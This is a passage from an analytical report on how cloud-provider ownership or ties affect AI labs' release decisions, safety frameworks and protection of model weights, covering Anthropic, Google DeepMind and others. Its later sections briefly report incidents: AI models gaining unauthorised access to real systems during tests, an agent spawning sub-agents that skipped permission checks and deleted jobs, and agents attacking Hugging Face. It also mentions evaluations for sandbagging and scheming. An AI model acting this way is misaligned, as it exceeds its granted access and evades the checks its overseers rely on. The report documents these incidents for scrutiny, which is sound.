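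Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Delaying or withholding a finished model while competitors kept releasing theirs would be better evidence of Anthropic's independence than any clause in the prospectus.

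### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic has kept one limit on the use of its models despite losing government work over it. It refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that marks a supplier as a threat to national security. By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

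The legal position was unsettled in November. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This is awkward for safety because the control that lets a lab enforce limits on dangerous uses becomes a reason for the government not to buy from it.

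The dispute could also have driven away the companies Anthropic depends on. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all had business with the American military to protect, but they kept doing business with Anthropic. Google bought its $10 billion of Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in March, after Trump's order. Amazon signed its computing contract and bought another $5 billion of shares in April, and it was still selling Claude through its cloud in June. Microsoft's minimum payments began on schedule in November.

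The suppliers' money made it easier for Anthropic to refuse. The same limits would have been much harder to keep for a lab that depended on government sales, or one whose investors withdrew at the first sign of trouble in Washington. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic still warned investors that, however the case ends, its reputation could be seriously harmed and customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

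Legal separation probably also helped. If Amazon had owned Anthropic outright, the decision to refuse would have belonged to executives who also sell cloud computing to the Pentagon, and a designation could have threatened those sales. As a minority investor without voting rights, Amazon could leave the decision to Anthropic and keep doing business with both sides. The separation protected a lab that wanted more limits than its investors did, but it would also have protected one that wanted fewer.

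## Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind outright, so no partner's contract can delay or speed up the lab's releases. Any check has to come from inside the company, from governments or from customers. DeepMind's founders saw this problem before they sold the lab, and they spent seven years seeking protection from its owner.

### The independence DeepMind asked for

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. When Google bought it in January 2014, the early investors made a 5,000% return, according to the magazine feature *DeepMind and Google*. The founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale. According to the feature, lawyers drew up an agreement that would give this board control of any AGI DeepMind built.

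Like the clause that later kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence from OpenAI, that provision covered only a technology that didn't exist yet. Google could still decide what to do with everything DeepMind made in the meantime. Neither company would say who sat on the board. The New York Times later reported that Elon Musk had hosted one of its meetings in 2015. By the end of that year, Musk had helped found OpenAI to compete with Google.

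DeepMind's health business was overseen more openly, by a panel of outside reviewers who published annual reports on its work with British hospitals. In 2018 Google took over the health team, and the panel ended. DeepMind had set up the panel itself, and nothing obliged the new managers to keep it.

The founders also wanted a different legal structure for the whole lab, and negotiated for years over a partial spin-out or a legal form used by nonprofit groups. Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report). If the talks had succeeded, Alphabet might have had to bargain for DeepMind's models, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's.

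DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet forgave £1.1 billion of its debts that year. OpenAI could threaten to look for other investors and customers, but DeepMind belonged to Alphabet and got nearly all its revenue from other Alphabet companies.

### The merger with Google Brain

Until 2023 Google had a second leading AI lab, Google Brain, which worked more closely with Google's products. DeepMind mostly did research, and managers elsewhere in Google decided what to launch. In September 2022 DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained to follow safety rules and cite evidence, but never released it.

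OpenAI launched ChatGPT two months later. In April 2023 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged the two labs under Hassabis to speed up their work and pool their computing power. The new Google DeepMind built Gemini, the family of models that now runs in most of Google's products. In 2024 Pichai also moved Google's responsible AI researchers and the team behind the Gemini app into the lab.

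The merger therefore gave DeepMind more say over releases than it had ever had, but it also made DeepMind a product division with deadlines. The head of the lab became responsible for building the models, testing them and running the chatbot, so safety researchers who wanted to delay a launch now answered to the same person as the managers who wanted to go ahead. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a long-serving DeepMind researcher, was running the lab by autumn 2026.

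### Who approves a release

Google DeepMind's current rules are in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026. They centre on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. A model reaches one such level if it could give enough help with a biological weapon to severely increase the expected harm. The framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research that a model speeds up or turns against its developers. Version 3.1 added "tracked" levels to identify lesser but still significant risks earlier.

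Staff test a new frontier model before its first outside release to see how close it comes to each critical level. They set an alert threshold below the critical level, so that a model should trigger a response before it becomes dangerous. If a model reaches a critical level, they add safeguards, try to break them and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An "appropriate governance function" must accept that risk before the release. For models that could accelerate AI research, risky uses inside Google need the same approval.

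Google doesn't name this governance function. The February 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework listed three bodies that might approve a response: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Legg led the first, and DeepMind's chief operating officer co-chaired the second. The current version's one paragraph on governance mentions none of them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, calls that section thin and notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment. The current version was the first that Google released without an announcement.

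All three councils belonged to the company. OpenAI's nonprofit committee has independence problems of its own, but the public knows who sits on it and that it can halt a release. There seems to be no public account of a Google council refusing to release a Gemini model, and outsiders can't tell whether every model was ready or the councils just don't refuse releases.

Under the framework, the decision also depends partly on what rivals have done. If another company already sells a model with the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, staff may count the added risk from Google's model as low. They may also accept weaker security for the model's weights if other labs protect similar models no better. This is reasonable for any single release, because a second model with the same ability may do little further damage. Across the industry, though, it lets the least careful lab lower the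 standard for the rest, and a lab under competitive pressure has a reason to interpret the comparison in its own favor.

### Bard

Google had a capable chatbot years before ChatGPT. According to The Wall Street Journal, two of its researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pushed to publicly release the system that became LaMDA, but executives refused, saying it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two researchers left in 2021 to found Character.ai. After ChatGPT appeared, Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff that the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up and had to move more conservatively.

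On February 6, 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch and a day before Microsoft presented the new Bing, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. In Google's advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023. In April, Bloomberg reported that one employee who tested it had called it "a pathological liar", and that another had received scuba-diving advice that could have killed someone. Members of the team that reviewed AI risks had advised that Bard wasn't ready. According to Bloomberg, the team's head, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who chose to launch Bard as a limited experiment.

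On either account, the people who found the risks could not stop the launch, and the people who could stop it worked for a company whose rival had just gained a huge audience. The replacement effect predicts this pattern, in which a company is cautious while its old business looks safe and hurries once someone else threatens it. Microsoft rushed out its chatbot in the same week, although it had almost no search profits to protect and a separate lab was advising it to slow down. The two companies had the same reason to hurry despite their different ownership arrangements.

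Alphabet's size made it careful after a scandal. In February 2024, users found that Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, such as racially diverse German soldiers in the Second World War. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, and it kept the feature off for about six months. A start-up whose only product was an image generator could hardly have done that.

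### The missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, on March 25, 2025, without a model card. It had promised the White House in 2023 to report on the safety of major new models, and made similar promises at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on April 2 that Google had tested the model before release and that the model's documentation was "forthcoming".

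Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on April 16, 22 days after the launch, and was six pages long. In it, Google said a detailed technical report would follow only once the 2.5 series became generally available. Google was treating the March version as a preview, although anyone could use it, and so chose when its promise to document new models began to apply. Kevin Bankston, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the card meagre. Fortune reported that he also worried about Google's plan to publish one full report per model family, since a version adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original.

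That August, in a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also objected that the card lacked substantive detail on outside evaluations and that Google wouldn't confirm whether government agencies had taken part. In its reply, five months after the launch, Google DeepMind named one government tester, the British AI Security Institute (AISI). It said that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" (Fortune (2025)).

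Nobody has shown that Google skipped any testing, and this is the strongest part of its defence. The lawmakers' complaint is about what the public could check, and the record supports them on that. But the lapse is weak evidence about the effect of ownership, because other labs had similar lapses in the same month. Meta, another owned lab, published a similarly short card for Llama 4, and OpenAI, a tied lab, released GPT-4.1 without a card.

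### Documents and outside tests for Gemini 3 and 4

Google's documentation has improved a great deal since then. The dates below come mainly from the company's announcements and Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*.

| Model | First outside access | General access | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 (public preview) | June 2025 | Six-page card on April 16, fuller card by late June |
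| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | Same day, as a preview | Card the same day, framework report the same month |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026 (cyber defenders) | October 13, 2026 | Card and long safety report in October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28, 2026 (cyber defenders) | November 10, 2026 | No card listed in early November |

With Gemini 3 Pro, Google published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate account of how it had applied its framework. Google still didn't name its outside testers. A reader of Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, objected that named testers could at least confirm Google's basic facts on the day of release, even if their full reports took longer.

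Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. Its sections cover independent testing for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and manipulation, and whether the model noticed it was being tested or deliberately underperformed. This is a different kind of document from the April 2025 card. But a gap remains, because defenders had been using Carbon for at least a week before any card appeared. The framework allows this because the governance function can waive the full assessment of a model's dangerous abilities for low-risk releases to a few trusted testers.

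Publishing more detail also lets outsiders test the company's reasoning. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to work secretly against its developers. Reviewers can find a weak step in such an argument, but they can't show what the company left out.

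OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the US government's AI testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine their models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements only in May 2026 (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). By then the centre had carried out more than 40 evaluations, and The Next Web reported that Gemini had faced no American government review before release. The programme is voluntary, and the two leading tied labs joined about two years before the owned ones. They may have had more to gain from it, since a government test reassures business customers who don't yet know a young company.

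Google used the process for Argon. It also gave Argon and Carbon to selected cyber defenders before anyone else, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic waited about two months before releasing a model of that class for general use, while Google waited 13 days each time. Google had said that wider access would follow additional testing, but the identical intervals suggest a planned schedule more than a wait for tests to finish.

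### Advertising money and slow releases

Google's advertising revenue paid for much of DeepMind's best-known work. The lab spent years on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and released its predictions for free. No investor was waiting for the lab's next product, so it could also employ people to study dangers that were still remote. The lab has since lost part of that freedom. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had begun to delay papers on generative AI by six months if they might help competitors. This also delays the work of safety researchers outside the company.

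Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and no new top model until Gemini 4 at the end of September, a gap that looks like patience at first sight. In May, Pichai had promised the next major release for June, but that model, widely expected to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, never came out (Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Google kept releasing smaller and cheaper models while OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead.

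Safety doesn't seem to have caused the delay. Mills reports that poor morale at DeepMind contributed to it, and Bloomberg reported that some employees found even Gemini 4 disappointing in internal tests, which Google denied. A company that misses a deadline gets more time, but it may spend all of it making the model work. OpenAI offers a better example of restraint from the same months. It scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over security problems, even though its bills were far larger relative to its income than Alphabet's.

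After a slow spell, Google released four Gemini 4 models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, between October 13 and November 18 (Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). They differ in speed and depth, so the later ones may have needed less new testing than unrelated models would. Even so, five weeks left little time to learn from each launch before the next.

### DeepMind's measure of its own speed

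In the Argon report, Google wrote that it had found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research. AI was automating parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) cites as evidence that an internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment.

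Under the framework, DeepMind reaches a critical level when its models have sped up AI development so much that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It would then owe a safety case for outside releases and risky internal uses, and the framework recommends much stronger protection of the weights. DeepMind measures the acceleration itself, largely from its own records, and bears the added burden if it finds any.

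On November 29 Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains and had helped it launch models faster (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)). He didn't suggest that the process ran without people. His account and the safety report can both be true, since AI might do much of the work while overall progress stays on its earlier trend, or the gains might have come after October. But they give different impressions, and each suits its audience. The safety report supports lighter obligations, and the interview makes the lab sound ahead.

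Anthropic told investors in the same month that it might "imminently" cross its own version of this line. It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's models had sped up research more than Google's, or whether Anthropic had a legal reason, because it was selling shares, to disclose a risk that Alphabet could leave in a technical report. An outside audit of DeepMind's index would help settle this and wouldn't require Google to reveal how it trains its models.

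### The threat to search and the balance sheet

Alphabet's wealth could let it take its time releasing AI products, but the threat to its search business could also push it to hurry. The launch of Bard helps separate these two effects. In 2022 Alphabet had about $60 billion of free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending), and it ended the year with about $114 billion in cash and securities. It was under no financial pressure to release anything, yet it launched Bard even though its own reviewers thought the chatbot wasn't ready.

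Alphabet has more reason than most labs to match a rival's launch quickly, because it has search revenue to protect. Search advertising brought in about $198 billion in 2024. If chatbots took a tenth of that, Alphabet would lose nearly $20 billion a year. To replace it, Google would need about 17 million subscribers to AI Ultra, its plan for heavy users, at the American starting price of $100 a month. A lab that only delays its own model gives up much less revenue. Alphabet's stake in Anthropic would offset only a little of the loss, because it owns less than 15% of that company.

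Alphabet now plans up to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). The AI build-out has pushed its free cash flow below zero, The Next Web reported that month in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The burst of Gemini 4 releases came at about the same time, so the need for cash might seem to have caused it.

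That reading has some problems. Google sold Carbon to developers at Argon's introductory price until the end of November and planned to double the price in December (Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). A company short of money would be less likely to start with a discount than one trying to win back developers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had also been behind both companies for months, which gave it a reason to hurry regardless of its cash flow.

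Negative free cash flow would also be easier for Alphabet to reverse than for a lab with fixed bills, such as Anthropic. If, to use invented figures, Alphabet's operations brought in $190 billion and it spent $205 billion on construction and chips, cutting that spending by about 7% would close the gap. Alphabet has leases and supply contracts that it can't easily drop, but much of its construction is optional, and its older businesses still make the money to pay for it.

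The threat to search therefore explains the timing of Google's rush better than its finances do. Its finances do explain how DeepMind went most of 2026 without a new top model and without having to ask investors for more money. An independent lab that fell behind for that long might have lost its funding or released whatever model it had.

Financial pressure could still grow if spending stays above income for several years. Shareholders would want the new data centres to earn money, and DeepMind would have to compete with Google's cloud customers for the chips it needs to run safety tests.

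## Protecting model weights held in another company's cloud

Google DeepMind keeps its models in data centers its parent company runs, mostly on chips the parent designed. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on other companies for much of the protection of their model weights. A lab can't recover stolen weights, and the thief can run the model without the lab's filters and monitoring. Weight security therefore affects the public as well as the lab's profits.

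### Where the weights sit

During training, a lab rents thousands of chips and repeatedly saves copies of the weights to storage in the same data centre. The lab's staff start the training run and decide which colleagues may open the files. The cloud provider has no legitimate reason to open them, but its employees maintain the machines, the network and the software that isolates customers from one another.

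Some labs have also kept weights on researchers' laptops. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, predicts that labs will increasingly keep weights only in data centres. This change removes many weak points, but it makes the lab more dependent on its host.

A finished model needs more copies, because it has to run wherever customers use it. In February 2026 Anthropic was selling its main models directly and through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure. It also supplied a version for national security work through Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users there needed security clearances, and Anthropic did not monitor what they did with the model.

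When a lab sells through Bedrock, Amazon copies the model into accounts that only its Bedrock team controls. Amazon's public documentation presents this as a protection for customers, since the lab can't see their prompts or the model's answers. The lab also can't log in to check how Amazon is guarding the copy. Microsoft similarly runs OpenAI's models on Azure separately from OpenAI's own services, and Google runs Claude for its Vertex customers. When Microsoft began selling Claude in November 2025, however, customers paid through Azure but Anthropic ran the model.

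### How labs and hosts divide the work

Amazon protects the buildings, hardware and basic cloud software, while customers protect their own data, passwords and settings. Amazon calls this general rule "shared responsibility". Microsoft divides the work in much the same way. Google prefers the term "shared fate" and promises customers more help with secure settings, but customers still have to control who can use their accounts.

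A lab training a model is an ordinary customer under these rules. Once it sells the model through the host's platform, the host takes over some of the lab's duties.

| Task | Lab trains on rented machines | Host sells the model on Bedrock | Cloud company owns the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the building and hardware | Host | Host | Parent company |
| Keep customers' systems apart | Host | Host | Parent company |
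| Decide who may open the weights | Lab | Host, for its own copy | Lab and parent company |
| Watch for theft | Each on its own systems | Mainly the host | Lab and parent company |

The published terms mostly cover the data of businesses that use a model. The contracts between labs and hosts are largely secret, but they could set out who pays if weights are stolen or who may inspect the defences. A lab that spends billions of dollars a year can presumably negotiate better protection than the standard terms offer.

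### RAND's five levels

Labs and governments often measure weight security on a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND. Each security level (SL) describes the strongest attacker that a lab could probably stop. The report covers 38 distinct routes of attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's security firm.

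| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
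| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A lab reaches the middle of the scale by gathering its copies of the weights onto a few closely watched systems, cutting the number of people with access, and preparing for a dishonest employee. The top levels require changes to the data centre. RAND's recommendations include networks with no outside connection, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and hardware that lets people use a model but not copy it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn the highest level into detailed requirements, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known.

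How well limits on outgoing data protect model weights depends partly on who controls the building. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them out in 33 minutes at one gigabyte a second. At one megabyte a second it would take 23 days, which gives the defenders much longer to notice. Anthropic lists such limits among its ten main controls, along with a second employee's approval for access to weights. But these limits do little against someone who can change the network's settings or remove equipment from the building, and in a rented data centre the people who can do that work for the host.

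An owned lab can redesign the whole system with one company's money. Alphabet, for example, can decide to isolate a building, change its chips and vet everyone who enters. A tied lab needs its host to agree to each change, and the host may not want to rebuild a data centre for one customer. If the lab uses several hosts, it needs agreement from each of them.

Each extra host also adds a place where the weights could be stolen. Suppose, using invented figures, that two hosts each have a 0.5% chance of losing the weights in a given year and a third has a 3% chance. If the risks are independent, adding the third host raises the lab's yearly risk from about 1% to about 4%. A thief needs only one copy, so excellent security at the first two hosts doesn't make up for weak security at the third. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's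 second risk report, Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing from providers with varying security.

Owning the data centres doesn't remove the problem. Google has many of its own, and since 2025 it has let some customers run Gemini on machines in the customers' buildings. A tied lab can also get some protection from confidential computing, which RAND recommended for weights. The chip encrypts data to hide it from the machine's operator, even during processing. But in October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine could defeat several leading versions, so the lab still has to trust whoever guards the building.

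Anthropic is taking on more of this work. In October 2026 it added goals for data-centre security to its public safety roadmap, because it is building data centres and increasingly renting whole machines without the host's usual software. In May, Anthropic had written that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might exist. By October it had built a prototype to test how much isolation would slow its staff, although it had not focused on physical security to match. It planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. Another prototype checks that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights, which could help a lab detect tampering with a copy.

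Even Google would struggle to reach SL5, the highest security level, on its own. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get there, which suggests that reaching SL5 depends on government help at least as much as on who owns the data centre.

### What the labs promise

Anthropic protects its most capable models under a standard it calls ASL-3, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Anthropic aims to make the weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. These attackers include criminal groups and corporate spies, but not state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with similar abilities, or "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as insiders with access to systems that process the weights.

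Anthropic broadened its exclusion of insiders shortly before the standard took effect. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, it excluded all insiders who were sophisticated or worked for a state.

This raised the question of whether employees of Amazon, Google or Microsoft can be Anthropic "insiders". Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that the word could only mean Anthropic's own staff, or at most its contractors. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies, and its cloud partners were large companies that had physical access to its weights and wanted to improve their own models. Habryka therefore thought Anthropic was probably breaking its promise.

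Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud where it deployed its models. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the threat Habryka described was outside the policy. Karnofsky understood "insider" to cover people at partner companies with authorised access, and thought Anthropic's own staff outnumbered them. Habryka answered that the policy's definition referred to access to the machines, not permission to open the weights, and could cover 2,000 to 3,000 people. Karnofsky conceded that he had been thinking of permission to open the weights and didn't know why the policy was worded that way.

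Habryka's reading fits the text better, because the text listed "internal employees" as possible attackers and dealt with partners' data centres separately. Karnofsky's point about the danger is reasonable. A cloud company that stole a customer's model would risk prosecution and the trust of its other customers, and Habryka put the chance at only about 6% that any of the three would think an attempt worthwhile within a year. But a dishonest technician could steal a model without the company's approval, either alone or as a foreign government's recruit. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report kept the exclusion and still didn't explain whether a host's employee could count as an insider.

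Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends stricter security for the whole industry than Anthropic promises to adopt alone. It recommends roughly SL4 security for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. Anthropic itself promises to maintain ASL-3 or better and to pursue more ambitious security research, because it "cannot commit" to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The policy would also let companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime stop treating one another as threats to their weights. If Google, Amazon and Microsoft joined such a regime, Anthropic could settle Habryka's question by trusting them.

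OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, requires security controls for models that reach its "High" level of dangerous capability. At the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt development until it has worked out adequate protections. The framework lists types of control, such as restricted access and independent audits, but doesn't use RAND's security levels.

Google DeepMind's framework did use them in its February 2025 version. It recommended SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for those that could automate it. Having a parent with its own data centres may have given DeepMind better security in practice, but it did not lead DeepMind to promise more. For a model that could help with biological weapons, DeepMind recommended less security than Anthropic promised under ASL-3, which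 is close to SL3 except on insider threats.

### Do large cloud providers have more reason to invest?

A large cloud provider can spread the cost of a security team over millions of customers, and one serious failure can damage its business with all of them. It should therefore spend more on security than a lab running its own small data centre would. Microsoft is the best test of this, because an official American investigation detailed how its defences had failed.

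In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They used a Microsoft signing key to pass as legitimate users. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021. It never established how the hackers got the key. The State Department discovered the intrusion through detailed activity records that it had paid Microsoft extra for.

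The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, reported in April 2024 that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and said the company had given security investment and risk management too low a priority. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021 after the process caused an outage, and had no automatic system for replacing them. The board found that other large cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked.

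The hackers took email, not model weights, but the findings are evidence that size doesn't ensure good security. Microsoft neglected a basic precaution even though it could afford it and had a huge reputation to protect. Customers who depend on a company's office software and cloud can't easily leave after a security failure, so the company loses less from the failure than its size suggests. Other providers had similar incentives but different results, probably because their managers had different priorities.

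Microsoft had launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it after the board's report. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security over new features when the two conflicted, and the company tied part of senior executives' pay to security goals. By September 2024, Microsoft counted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the programme. It also moved its signing keys into specialised hardware and automated their replacement.

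In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Microsoft's identity system that could have let an attacker take over the accounts of almost any organisation using it. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. The same month, ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. American "escorts" supervised them but often lacked the skill to judge the engineers' work. Microsoft ended the practice for the Pentagon's systems days later. The report is relevant to Habryka's worry because even the Pentagon had trouble knowing which of its host's employees could reach its machines.

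Microsoft acted faster after investigators and reporters publicly embarrassed it. The Trump administration weakened that source of pressure in January 2025 by dismissing the review board's members.

A financial stake in the lab gives a host a more direct reason to protect the weights. If a theft cut Anthropic's value by 5% from its September level, Amazon's holding would lose about $12 billion, slightly more than a year of Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon. A host with no shares would lose only future rent and any payments its contract required. In this respect, a tied lab may be safer with a host that has invested in it than with one that only rents it machines. Neither an investor nor a full owner would bear most of the harm if the thief used the model to attack the public.

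### What has gone wrong at the labs

The security failures that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 mostly began with smaller contractors or its own settings. In April, an outsider told the company that contractors at data-labelling firms, which rate a model's answers for use in training, had exploited a flaw to get an access key. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which they had access to for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the route the day it found out. Nobody took weights or customer data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

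In a separate failure, from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working for such firms used Anthropic's models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*).

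In July, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. An outside evaluator had misconfigured its test environment, which gave the models internet access (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). Anthropic had removed the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, so containment depended on the evaluator's environment.

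An Anthropic employee also caused a failure by giving an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines holding very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee nor the agents, so the company found out only because of the deletions. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no records to confirm that.

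None of these accounts blames Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a merger with any of them would have done little to prevent the failures, because Anthropic would still have hired data-labelling firms and evaluators, and its employees would still have run agents on sensitive machines. The record is probably incomplete, since a host that lost control of a customer's weights might not know it, and neither company would want to publicise it. Labs can also endanger hosts, as happened in July when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

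### When the host builds rival models

A host may learn a lot about a lab's work without stealing anything. All three cloud providers in the FTC's study were developing models that could compete with their partners'. One called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model could catch up. Several had access to some of their partners' core technology and, in certain cases, the right to test or sell it. Another company described employees placed at a partner firm as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

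Cloud providers also see which models customers choose on their platforms, including models from labs they haven't invested in. At least one used this data to make business decisions about its own models. An internal document at one of the companies discussed the risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research. The FTC's staff did not assess whether any of this was illegal.

Guarding the weights doesn't protect a lab's knowledge of how to train better models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a training method can leave the lab in a short conversation or a glance at someone's screen, and it describes 44 routes by which such knowledge could leak. A rival can also train its own model on a lab's outputs, which one of the cloud providers in the FTC study planned to do. Anthropic considers an attempt to copy its models this way successful if it collects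 roughly 10,000 or more exchanges and produces a real improvement in risky abilities such as hacking. A busy cloud platform handles far more exchanges than that, so the lab depends on the contract and the host's honesty to keep them out of the host's own training data.

This conflict can weaken safety in two ways. If a host copies a lab's methods, another developer gets dangerous abilities sooner, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and the lab loses some of the lead that might have let it slow down. A lab that fears copying may also tell its host less about how its systems work and where they are weak, though the host needs some of this information to defend them. Shared knowledge can also help safety, since methods for blocking misuse spread as easily as methods for training stronger models.

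A lab owned by its cloud provider doesn't have to hide its methods from a competitor that runs its machines. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, which owns xAI, is at the opposite extreme. SpaceX isn't one of Anthropic's main investors, so it has less reason than Amazon to protect Claude's value. Anthropic's safety policy has a senior employee review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships. Even when the company is short of chips, that person may have to object to a deal that gives a competitor too much access to the weights.

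## Release speed and testing compared across owned, tied and independent labs

Labs' release dates, published tests and safety frameworks are easier to check than their protection of model weights, which no public index grades because companies disclose too little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses such evidence to grade the conduct of nine labs, and the nonprofit SaferAI rates what labs promise in their safety frameworks. If ownership by a data-centre company affects how careful labs are, labs with similar owners should get similar scores.

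### How the indices grade labs

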